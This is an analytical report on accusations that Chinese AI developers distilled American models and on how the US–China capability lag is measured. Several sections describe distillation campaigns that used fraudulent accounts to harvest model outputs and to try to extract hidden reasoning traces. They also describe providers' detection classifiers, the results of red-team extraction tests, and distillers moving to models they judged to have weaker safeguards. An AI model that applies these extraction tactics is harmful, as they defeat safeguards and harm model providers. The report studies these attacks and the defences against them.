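### Experiments on how much distillation adds

DeepSeek's 2025 paper also compares distillation with reinforcement learning on the same small model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen. DeepSeek trained one version with its own large-scale reinforcement learning and another on R1's 800,000 examples. The first scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the distilled version scored 72.6% and took less computing power to train. R1 itself scored 79.8%, and DeepSeek concluded that advancing beyond the teacher model would take stronger base models and more reinforcement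 learning.

Anthropic tested how much full reasoning traces help a student model, according to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. A student that learned from the complete reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. With summaries of the reasoning, it solved 71.8%. Full traces therefore cut failures by almost a third. The comparison does not show what the student would have scored without any help from Claude, a baseline that would better measure what a Chinese developer gains.

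OpenAI also found that student models trained on exact traces beat those trained on summaries in programming and defensive security, even after some further reinforcement learning (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). Both companies published these results while defending their decision to hide their models' reasoning, so they had an interest in showing that the traces are valuable. DeepSeek had no such motive, and its experiment points the same way.

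### The evidence against Chinese developers

#### Accounts and traffic

The most direct evidence comes from American companies' records of who used their models. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Most of the published figures on the volume of harvesting come from Anthropic, which does not allow companies in China to use Claude.

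Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published that same month, attributed more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three developers. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* describes a June letter to two senators in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts.

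The figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, are much larger. They cover different periods, so the daily averages allow a fairer comparison:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
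| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of running a resale service to collect them.

Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, information attached to the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. In Moonshot's case, that information matched the public profiles of senior staff. Nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic also says some developers had Claude write parts of the software that processed its outputs for training, which would make their purpose fairly clear. Outsiders cannot check any of this, but the accusations are specific enough that making a false one would be risky for Anthropic.

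The volumes are harder to interpret than the identities. A programming assistant can send dozens of requests on one task, so 151 million exchanges may represent only a few million tasks. Developers also send a rival's model thousands of questions to compare it with their own, and their engineers may simply like using Claude to write code. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude for its own AI research as well as for distillation.

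Anthropic alleges that the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot passed off the replies as coming from its own model, Kimi. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, about an eighth of its average daily traffic to Claude between May and July. Anthropic says the companies also saved some of these exchanges for training.

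DeepSeek's July campaign cannot have helped V4, which came out in April. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report are fewer than a fifth of the examples it used to distill R1 into small models, so they would have added little unless DeepSeek used them mainly for grading, which Anthropic says was one of its aims. Moonshot's 23 million exchanges took place while it was preparing K3, so they could have helped that model.

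Anthropic has a stake in these figures as a competitor and a supporter of export controls. In February it argued that people were wrong to take Chinese progress as proof that the controls had failed, because much of that progress depended on American models. In July it urged tighter controls, arguing that unauthorized distillation was rapidly closing the gap (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). None of the three developers named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation.

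#### The White House memorandum

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. He wrote that they had used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. This figure resembles the count Anthropic had published two months earlier. The government may have had its own intelligence, or it may mostly have repeated what companies had told it.

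Kratsios conceded that such copies lack the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He argued that they only appear to match American models, at a fraction of the cost. The memorandum came out shortly before President Trump's trip to Beijing, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), so it may also have served as a bargaining tool. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

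Kratsios later claimed more specifically that Moonshot had trained K3 on outputs of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. Anthropic's September report gives this little support. According to the report, most of the forwarded requests in the Moonshot case went to Opus, an older and weaker model family, and the only attempt to distill Fable it describes was by Z.ai. Kratsios may have had evidence that Anthropic did not publish.

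#### The September advisory

The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency went further on September 8. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said that Chinese companies had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the accusations against each, including that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying that Beijing ordered them.

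The agencies also called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, in a passage that CyberScoop quotes. This claim is stronger than the published evidence can support. Traffic data can show that a company collected outputs, but not how much those outputs improved its models. DeepSeek's compressed attention and Moonshot's fixed-size memory cannot have come from Claude's answers, because those answers do not contain Claude's design. The agencies may have unreleased intelligence from inside the companies that would justify the claim.

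A Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and China's Ministry of Commerce called them "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Neither the embassy nor the ministry addressed the details. None of the six companies answered questions from The Next Web or other reporters. An innocent company would have good reason to deny specific charges, but it might also stay silent on legal advice or to avoid a dispute between governments.

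#### The SCSP report and Chinese documents

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, published a report on distillation in October. Its headline figure, at least 44.8 million exchanges through roughly 49,000 accounts, comes from Anthropic's February and June disclosures, so it adds no independent evidence. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, SCSP's online companion to the report, describes the numbers as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

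SCSP also charts the two countries' best models on an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single estimate of capability. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. SCSP warns that benchmark data cannot separate China's own progress from the effects of distillation. The agencies say the distillation campaigns began by late 2024 at the latest, and most of the narrowing came before then. This timing counts somewhat against distillation as the main explanation, although Chinese developers may have used American outputs earlier on a smaller scale.

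A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings, recruitment notices and government documents found Chinese organizations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic ones, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). This evidence does not rely on American companies' claims. But the documents cover many kinds of organizations, and researchers elsewhere also train models on the outputs of commercial ones. Distillation is not illegal in itself, although it can breach a provider's terms of service, and opening accounts under false identities can be fraud. Fortune (2026) describes a debate over what counts as copying and what is standard industry practice.

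#### Models that identify themselves as Claude

Some Chinese models have answered "Claude" when users asked which model they were, and DeepSeek V3 often gave its name as ChatGPT when it came out in December 2024. Training on another model's answers can cause this, because the new model copies the name from those answers.

Ordinary web text can also lead a model to give the wrong name, because since 2023 it has included many copied conversations with ChatGPT and Claude. In December 2023, Google's Gemini identified itself in Chinese as Ernie, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, and hardly anyone thinks Google needed to distill Ernie. Programming tools can cause the same mistake. A developer who runs a Chinese model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, may send it hidden instructions that describe it as Claude. And if Moonshot forwarded requests to Claude, as Anthropic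 alleges, some users who asked Kimi its name may have been talking to Claude. A wrong name is therefore weak evidence of distillation by itself. The absence of such mistakes doesn't show much either, because a careful distiller would remove the names before training.

#### Similarities of style

Analysts have also compared how models write. Copyleaks, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text, reported in March 2025 that its software classified 74% of R1's texts as written by OpenAI's models. A few months later, Sam Paech, who runs a writing benchmark, found that R1's most characteristic words had become more like those of Google's Gemini after an update.

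If a model's style suddenly shifts from resembling one company's models to resembling another's, that is stronger evidence of training on the second company's outputs than a constant resemblance would be, since the general mix of text on the web changes slowly. But the developer may not have collected the outputs itself, since it could pick up Gemini's style, for example, from public datasets that other people generated with Gemini. Similar style is also weak evidence of similar ability, because a few thousand examples can change how a model writes without making it much better at mathematics.

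#### Weak results in cybersecurity

K3 compares much worse with American models at writing software exploits than on general tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain this. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for offensive hacking, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but very little exploit writing. A model trained on it would do well on the usual benchmarks without learning to write exploits.

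Other explanations fit too. Writing exploits is difficult, and a model that is somewhat weaker overall may be much weaker on the hardest tasks. Moonshot may also have chosen to train K3 less on hacking than on the office and programming work that customers pay for. Anthropic's own research also complicates the argument. It found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous cybersecurity skills even when the exchanges contain little about cybersecurity, because better general reasoning carries over.

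GLM-5.3 could provide a better test. Anthropic says Z.ai specifically targeted the cybersecurity abilities of American models before releasing GLM-5.3. If the model improved far more at exploit writing than at other tasks, that would be evidence that the targeting had a direct effect, although Z.ai's own training on the same kind of problem could also have contributed.

### Countermeasures and signs of effect

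The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on April 22, 2026. The bill would require the government to assess distillation campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In the White House memorandum, Kratsios promised mainly to share information with American companies and help them coordinate. In *AI Distillation Attacks*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, called for further measures to hold companies accountable and address the link between distillation and access to chips.

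The US government has been slower to punish anyone. It considered adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies, but held back to avoid tension with Beijing, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026). That case concerned military and intelligence links, not distillation. By mid-October, the United States had not listed any Chinese developer of open-weight models over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

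In September the three agencies suggested that companies could subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers without telling them. This would make the stolen data less useful, but wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers without knowing why.

American developers have done more themselves to prevent distillation. Anthropic now shows users only summaries of Claude's reasoning, limits new accounts' ability to change earlier parts of a conversation, and runs classifiers that look for attempts to extract the reasoning. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt, and says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers who were paying for trillions of tokens. These measures also affect legitimate customers. Some have to rewrite their software, and the classifiers wrongly block fewer than one in a thousand harmless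 requests. O'Shei adds that hiding the reasoning makes it harder for customers to notice when an automated system is going wrong.

Anthropic and OpenAI report large effects from their defenses against distillation. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that distillers now harvest 90% to 99% less data. OpenAI's testers extracted protected reasoning in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. These results exclude any distillation that Anthropic did not detect and any attacks that OpenAI's testers did not try.

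Distillers can move to another company's models. Anthropic says Z.ai's researchers gave up on Fable and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American lab's best model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. Data a developer has already collected remains useful for training later models.

The delay of GLM-5.5 is the best sign so far that the safeguards affect the models themselves, but the evidence comes from one anonymous source in The Business Times. Technical failures or a lack of chips can also delay the training of such a large model, and Z.ai has not commented publicly on the cause.

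## How a lag in months is calculated

If American defenses against distillation slow Chinese developers down, the Chinese lag should grow. To measure the lag, analysts must decide which American model each Chinese model matches. They combine a model's results on many tests into one score, then find when American models reached that score. Choices at either step can change the measured lag by several months.

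### From test results to a score

Raw percentages are hard to compare because tests differ in difficulty. Analysts also replace tests once the best models solve nearly every task, so a model from 2026 and one from 2023 may have few tests in common. Most headline figures therefore rely on item response theory, a method for scoring exams that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. If model i has ability θ_i and task j has difficulty δ_j, the model solves the task with probability

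p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. One more unit of ability raises its chance to 73%, and one less lowers it to 27%. The model's odds, its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, equal e^(θ_i − δ_j), so a more able model's odds are higher than a less able model's by the same factor on every task.

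Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so a computer program starts with guesses and adjusts them until the predicted probabilities fit the table of successes and failures as closely as possible. The table can have gaps, as long as enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests.

Suppose model A solves 50% of test X and model B solves 80%. If all the tasks in X are equally hard, B has four times A's odds of success (4 compared with 1). On a harder test Y, B solves 20% and model C solves 60%, so C has six times B's odds (1.5 compared with 0.25). C therefore has 4 × 6 = 24 times A's odds, although the two never took the same test. Analysts can link models released several years apart this way, but errors accumulate with each link.

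Only differences between scores have meaning, because adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Analysts can choose the zero and the unit of their scale.

This version of the theory also makes strong assumptions. It assumes each model has a single ability, as if a model good at mathematics were equally good at hacking. It also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. As a result, two models that attempt the same equally weighted tasks and solve the same number get the same score, even if one solves harder tasks.

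### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4

The most detailed public example comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." The department's leaders therefore have a stake in the results, but CAISI publishes its method and most of its scores.

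In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five domains, which it had chosen before seeing the results. The table compares V4 with two American models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
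| Software engineering | PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| Combined score | | 800 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

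CAISI ran V4 on rented Nvidia chips and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond result to check that it had set the model up correctly. It used the same software and limits on text length for every model it tested as an agent. It tested V4 on only a sample of the hacking exercises in CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated the full result from the exercises' fitted difficulties.

To calculate the combined scores, CAISI also used older benchmarks and models, for a total of 16 benchmarks and 35 models. It gave each domain equal weight, so ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning, counts as much as all three mathematics tests together. The weighting affects V4's score because V4 beat Opus 4.6 on every mathematics test but did much worse on ARC-AGI-2. Overall, V4 was 199 points behind.

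On CAISI's scale, 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in odds. The 460 points between V4 and GPT-5.5 therefore mean that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving any given task:

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time (14/15). If V4 solves it 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61% of the time. If V4 already solves it 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 can improve only to about 99%.

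The benchmark averages in the table differ by much less than these odds suggest. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.5's score of 79% corresponds to odds only 4.4 times V4's. One reason is that benchmarks mix tasks of different difficulty. On a hypothetical test, both models solve a third of the tasks and both fail another third. If V4 solves half of the remaining tasks and GPT-5.5 solves 93%, their overall scores are 50% and 64%, although GPT-5.5's odds on those remaining tasks are fourteen times V4's. The simplicity of the formula may also explain some of the difference. Checking this would require results for individual tasks, not just averages.

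#### Turning points into months

CAISI found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released on August 7, 2025. V4 came out in late April 2026, so it was about eight months behind. The agency also drew a straight trend line through each country's record-setting models and found that the American line tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly the same amount of time.

The calculation compares V4 with the earliest American model at its level, not the most recent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had a similar score (749 ± 46) and came out only a month before V4, but GPT-5 had already reached that level.

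If GPT-5's score was also about 800, the American frontier rose by 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. At that rate, V4's margin of error of 28 points equals about half a month of progress. If GPT-5's score is equally uncertain, the difference between V4's and GPT-5's scores has a margin of error of about 40 points, or three weeks. But these margins cover only chance variation on CAISI's tests. On the tests DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 appeared to be only about two months behind.

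The choice of dates can change the estimated lag by more than the margin of error. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 but released it in April 2025. Counting from the announcement rather than the release would add almost four months to the lag of any Chinese model that matched o3.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes the other main series of lag figures. It bases them on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the composite index of many benchmarks that SCSP charted. The index uses a similar formula to CAISI's but works with a model's average score on each benchmark instead of its results on individual tasks:

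expected score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, scores climb steeply once models reach that level, but they climb gradually when the tasks range from very easy to very hard. Epoch AI estimates all three sets of numbers together, so overlapping tests connect old models to new ones.

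The scale is defined by fixing the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, so the frontier had risen by about one point a month since GPT-5. A point on this scale therefore represents much more progress than a point on CAISI's.

#### The lag between Chinese and American models

Using data from 2023 to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For each day, its analysts took the highest-scoring Chinese model to date and counted back to the last day when the leading American model scored no higher. They treated scores within one point as equal.

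By this method, the lag grows by one day each day until a better Chinese model appears, then drops. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4. Measuring only on the day of a major Chinese release usually gives a shorter lag than averaging over all days.

The one-point rule makes the results sensitive to small revisions. In its data to December 2025, Epoch AI gave o3 a score of 146.8 and the best Chinese models about 145.3, so no Chinese model had matched o3 and the lag at the end of the year was eight and a half months. Epoch AI later recalculated the whole index with more results. In the scores from May 2026, o3 has 147.3 points and DeepSeek V3.2, released on December 1, 2025, has 146.5, which is close enough to count as a match. V3.2 is also within a point of xAI's Grok 4, so China had been behind only since GPT-5 came out in August. Although no model had changed,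 the lag at the end of 2025 falls to less than five months.

#### The lag between open and closed models

Epoch AI also measures how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. This differs from the lag of Chinese models, because American companies such as Meta have also released leading open-weight models and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed. In 2026 the two comparisons largely overlap, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

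In October 2025, Epoch AI reported an average lag of three months since the start of 2023. The unrounded estimate was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. The lag had sometimes disappeared. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for January 1 to May 28, 2026. To account for uncertainty, its analysts used bootstrapping, which means they drew many random samples from the benchmark results and recalculated the index for each. They compared the open-weight and closed models within each sample. Many errors affect both models in the same way, so they cancel out in this comparison. The analysts counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples.

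This is a generous test for the follower. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose from four months to six. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 when it came out on April 20, 2026, shows how much the rule matters:

| Rule for dating K2.6 | American model used | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Count from the release of the model it matched | GPT-5 (150.0), August 7, 2025 | 8.5 months |
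| Count from the release that put the leader ahead | Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), November 18, 2025 | 5 months |
| Treat the leaders of late 2025 as equal to K2.6 | Opus 4.6 (155.3), February 5, 2026 | 2.5 months |

CAISI's comparison of V4 with GPT-5 uses the rule in the top row. Epoch AI's stricter estimate uses the middle one, and its headline estimate allows ties, as in the bottom row. The bottom row is only an illustration, because whether K2.6 counts as tied with those leaders depends on the individual samples. All three results come from the same scores, so a reported "five-month lag" means little unless the rule is also given.

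The gap in points offers a check on the lag in months. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points between the best open-weight and closed models in early 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11, and compared it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so the gap equals about eight months of progress at the recent American pace. That is twice Epoch's headline lag and close to CAISI's figure for V4, so the two organizations disagree less about the models than their headline figures do.

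Epoch AI says its figure may still be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and because leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models. The index can include only models with enough public results, so it measures the gap between released models and misses any further lead American companies have with unreleased ones.

### Whether the lag is growing or shrinking

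The lag was clearly shorter in 2026 than in early 2024, when China had no match for GPT-4 more than a year after its release. The direction since early 2025 is much less certain. The gap in points that SCSP charted widened again during 2025, but the main estimates of the lag in months don't point clearly either way:

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models, average since 2023 | 3.5 months |
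| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5 | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, average for January to May | 4 months |
| CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

The estimated lag of open models behind closed ones rose by half a month between October and May, which is far too little to establish a trend when the earlier estimate could be off by two months or more. Epoch AI had also changed its method of averaging. The gap in points rose from 7 to 8, but these figures aren't comparable because Epoch AI had recalculated the scores. In October, o3 was about 6 points below GPT-5, but after the recalculation they were less than 3 points apart.

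#### From eight months to six

CAISI's 2025 reports don't give a lag in months, so they can't be used to extend its series backwards. In September, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

In December, CAISI called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Compared with Anthropic's Opus 4, which was five and a half months older, K2 Thinking did better in mathematics (84% against 67% on OTIS-AIME) and worse in software engineering (56% against 67% on SWE-bench Verified). Without a combined score, one could argue that K2 Thinking was ahead of Opus 4 or that it was behind.

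The agency's July 2026 report found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16, had similar overall capabilities to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. This implies a lag of six months, compared with eight for V4, so China appears to have narrowed the gap by two months in less than two months.

The individual results make this doubtful. GLM-5.2 and V4 took eight of the same tests, and GLM-5.2 was clearly better on only one, the hacking exercises, where it scored 39% against an estimated 32% for V4. On PortBench it scored slightly lower, 42% against 44%. The differences on the other six tests were also small enough to be due to chance. Yet CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to an American model four months newer than the one it had matched to V4.

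Changes in the tests may explain much of this. Between the two reports, CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had done badly, and added ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It also ran the mathematics tests with a prompt from Z.ai, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. V4 too might have scored closer to the frontier on the July tests. The safest conclusion is that the best Chinese models were six to eight months behind in mid-2026, and there is no firm evidence that the gap changed within that range.

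#### Why a trend is hard to detect

CAISI's trend lines could in principle show whether the lag is changing. If American scores rise by a points a month and Chinese scores by b, the lag changes every month by

1 − b/a

If Chinese scores rise 10% more slowly than American ones, the lag grows by a tenth of a month each month, or 1.2 months a year. Detecting such a change would require measuring both rates very precisely.

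The data are too sparse to show whether the lag is slowly growing or shrinking. CAISI fits its lines only to models released since o1 that set a new record for their country, and its reports suggest that perhaps six Chinese models qualify. If there were six, spread between January 2025 and June 2026, with scores that typically fell about 50 points from the line, the Chinese rate of progress would be uncertain by about 10 points a month in either direction. The American rate is 54 points a month, so the lag could grow or shrink by about two months a year without this being visible in the data. The American line is also uncertain. CAISI shows the uncertainty in each line by shading the area around it that plausible straight trends could pass through.

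The gap in points can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. If American progress doubled in speed and Chinese developers followed the same path eight months later, the gap in points would eventually double while the lag stayed at eight months. If American progress slowed instead, the gap in points could shrink with no change in the lag.

#### After July 2026

CAISI has not published an overall lag for the Chinese models that followed GLM-5.2. Its parent agency, NIST, lists two later assessments of Chinese models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking and related skills. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI's September 17 assessment of GLM-5.3 has the same scope. CAISI has since become CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and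 Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists the state of international competition among the subjects the center should assess. McGuire's estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag, made after K3's release, fits the earlier measurements but is an expert's judgment.

In the autumn of 2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later that autumn, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. These figures don't necessarily contradict each other, because the first is a gap in performance at a single time and the second is a possible future lag.

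Percentages are especially misleading on scales with an arbitrary zero. In April 2026, V4 scored 37% below GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale, while K2.6 scored 4% below GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's. Yet both Chinese models were at about the level of GPT-5, which was then more than eight months old.

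## Why estimates of the lag disagree

Published figures for how far the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones in 2026 include 2.7%, four months and up to nine months. These figures measure different things, so several could be right at once.

The 2.7% figure comes from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute, and compares users' votes on the two countries' best models in March. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The 3% that China Daily reported is Bloomberg Intelligence's October figure. 凤凰网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026) gives the LiveBench scores that this figure appears to be based on. LiveBench is a collection of questions, puzzles and tasks.

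Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, announced in July that open models trailed closed ones by 3%. Its September update put the lag at 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Neither figure directly compares China with the United States. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

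*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months, but only in hacking skills. Ahmed warned in November that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, which is a forecast rather than a measurement.

Even for a single model, different tests give very different lags. yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and finds the earliest closed model that scored as high as each open-weight one. The table sets these lags beside the government institutes' results for the same models:

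| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| CAISI, combined score | 8 months | 6 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network | at least 7 months | just under 7 months |

DeepSeek itself estimated V4's lag at three to six months, according to crypto.news' *DeepSeek says its new V4 models trail OpenAI and Google by months*.

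### Votes and percentages

Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A should win this share of the votes:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Dividing the difference by the Chinese model's rating gives Stanford's percentage:

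39 / 1,464 ≈ 2.7%

This percentage means little because the zero is arbitrary, as on CAISI's and Epoch AI's scales. If Arena had set every rating 1,000 points lower, users' votes would be the same, but the gap would be 39/464, or 8.4%. A 39-point lead predicts that users will prefer the American model about 56% of the time, wherever the zero is set.

The best American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, the same 39-point gap put the Chinese model about five months behind. This estimate is rough because it uses only two dates, but it is much closer to the other estimates than the 2.7% figure suggests.

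Arena's votes show which answers people like, and users often can't tell which of two difficult proofs is correct. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that developers can improve their ratings by testing several versions of a model on the site, or by training on conversations like Arena's. Meta, an American company, faced similar accusations in 2025, when critics said it had used special versions of Llama 4 to climb the rankings and had possibly trained on test questions. Meta disputed the accusations.

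LiveBench scores have a true zero and a maximum of 100, so the gap between two models can be measured by the points they earned or the points they lost. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 81.1, and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The difference is 2.8% of the higher score, which rounds to Bloomberg Intelligence's 3%. It is equally valid to say that DeepSeek's model lost 14% more points than Anthropic's (18.9 compared with 16.6).

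Percentage gaps tend to shrink as scores approach the ceiling, even if the follower isn't catching up. Suppose the leader always has three times the follower's odds of solving a task, and the follower takes the same time to reach each of the leader's old scores:

| Follower's score | Leader's score | Gap as a share of the leader's score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 33% |
| 75% | 90% | 17% |
| 90% | 96.4% | 7% |
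| 96.4% | 98.8% | 2% |

The lag in months stays the same throughout. Real results show a similar effect. In CAISI's tests, V4 was 6% behind GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond, which both models had nearly mastered, and 42% behind on the much harder ARC-AGI-2. Some of the fall in Bloomberg Intelligence's figure, from 15% early in 2026 to 3% in October, could therefore come from rising scores rather than faster Chinese progress. Robert Lea, the analyst responsible for the figure, warned that such rankings change.

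Mistakes in a test further lower the highest score a model can get. If the answer key is wrong for a tenth of the questions, a perfect model scores only about 90%, and strong models' scores cluster just below that. A review that Stanford HAI cites found invalid questions in all nine benchmarks it examined, from 2% of questions in one to 42% in another.

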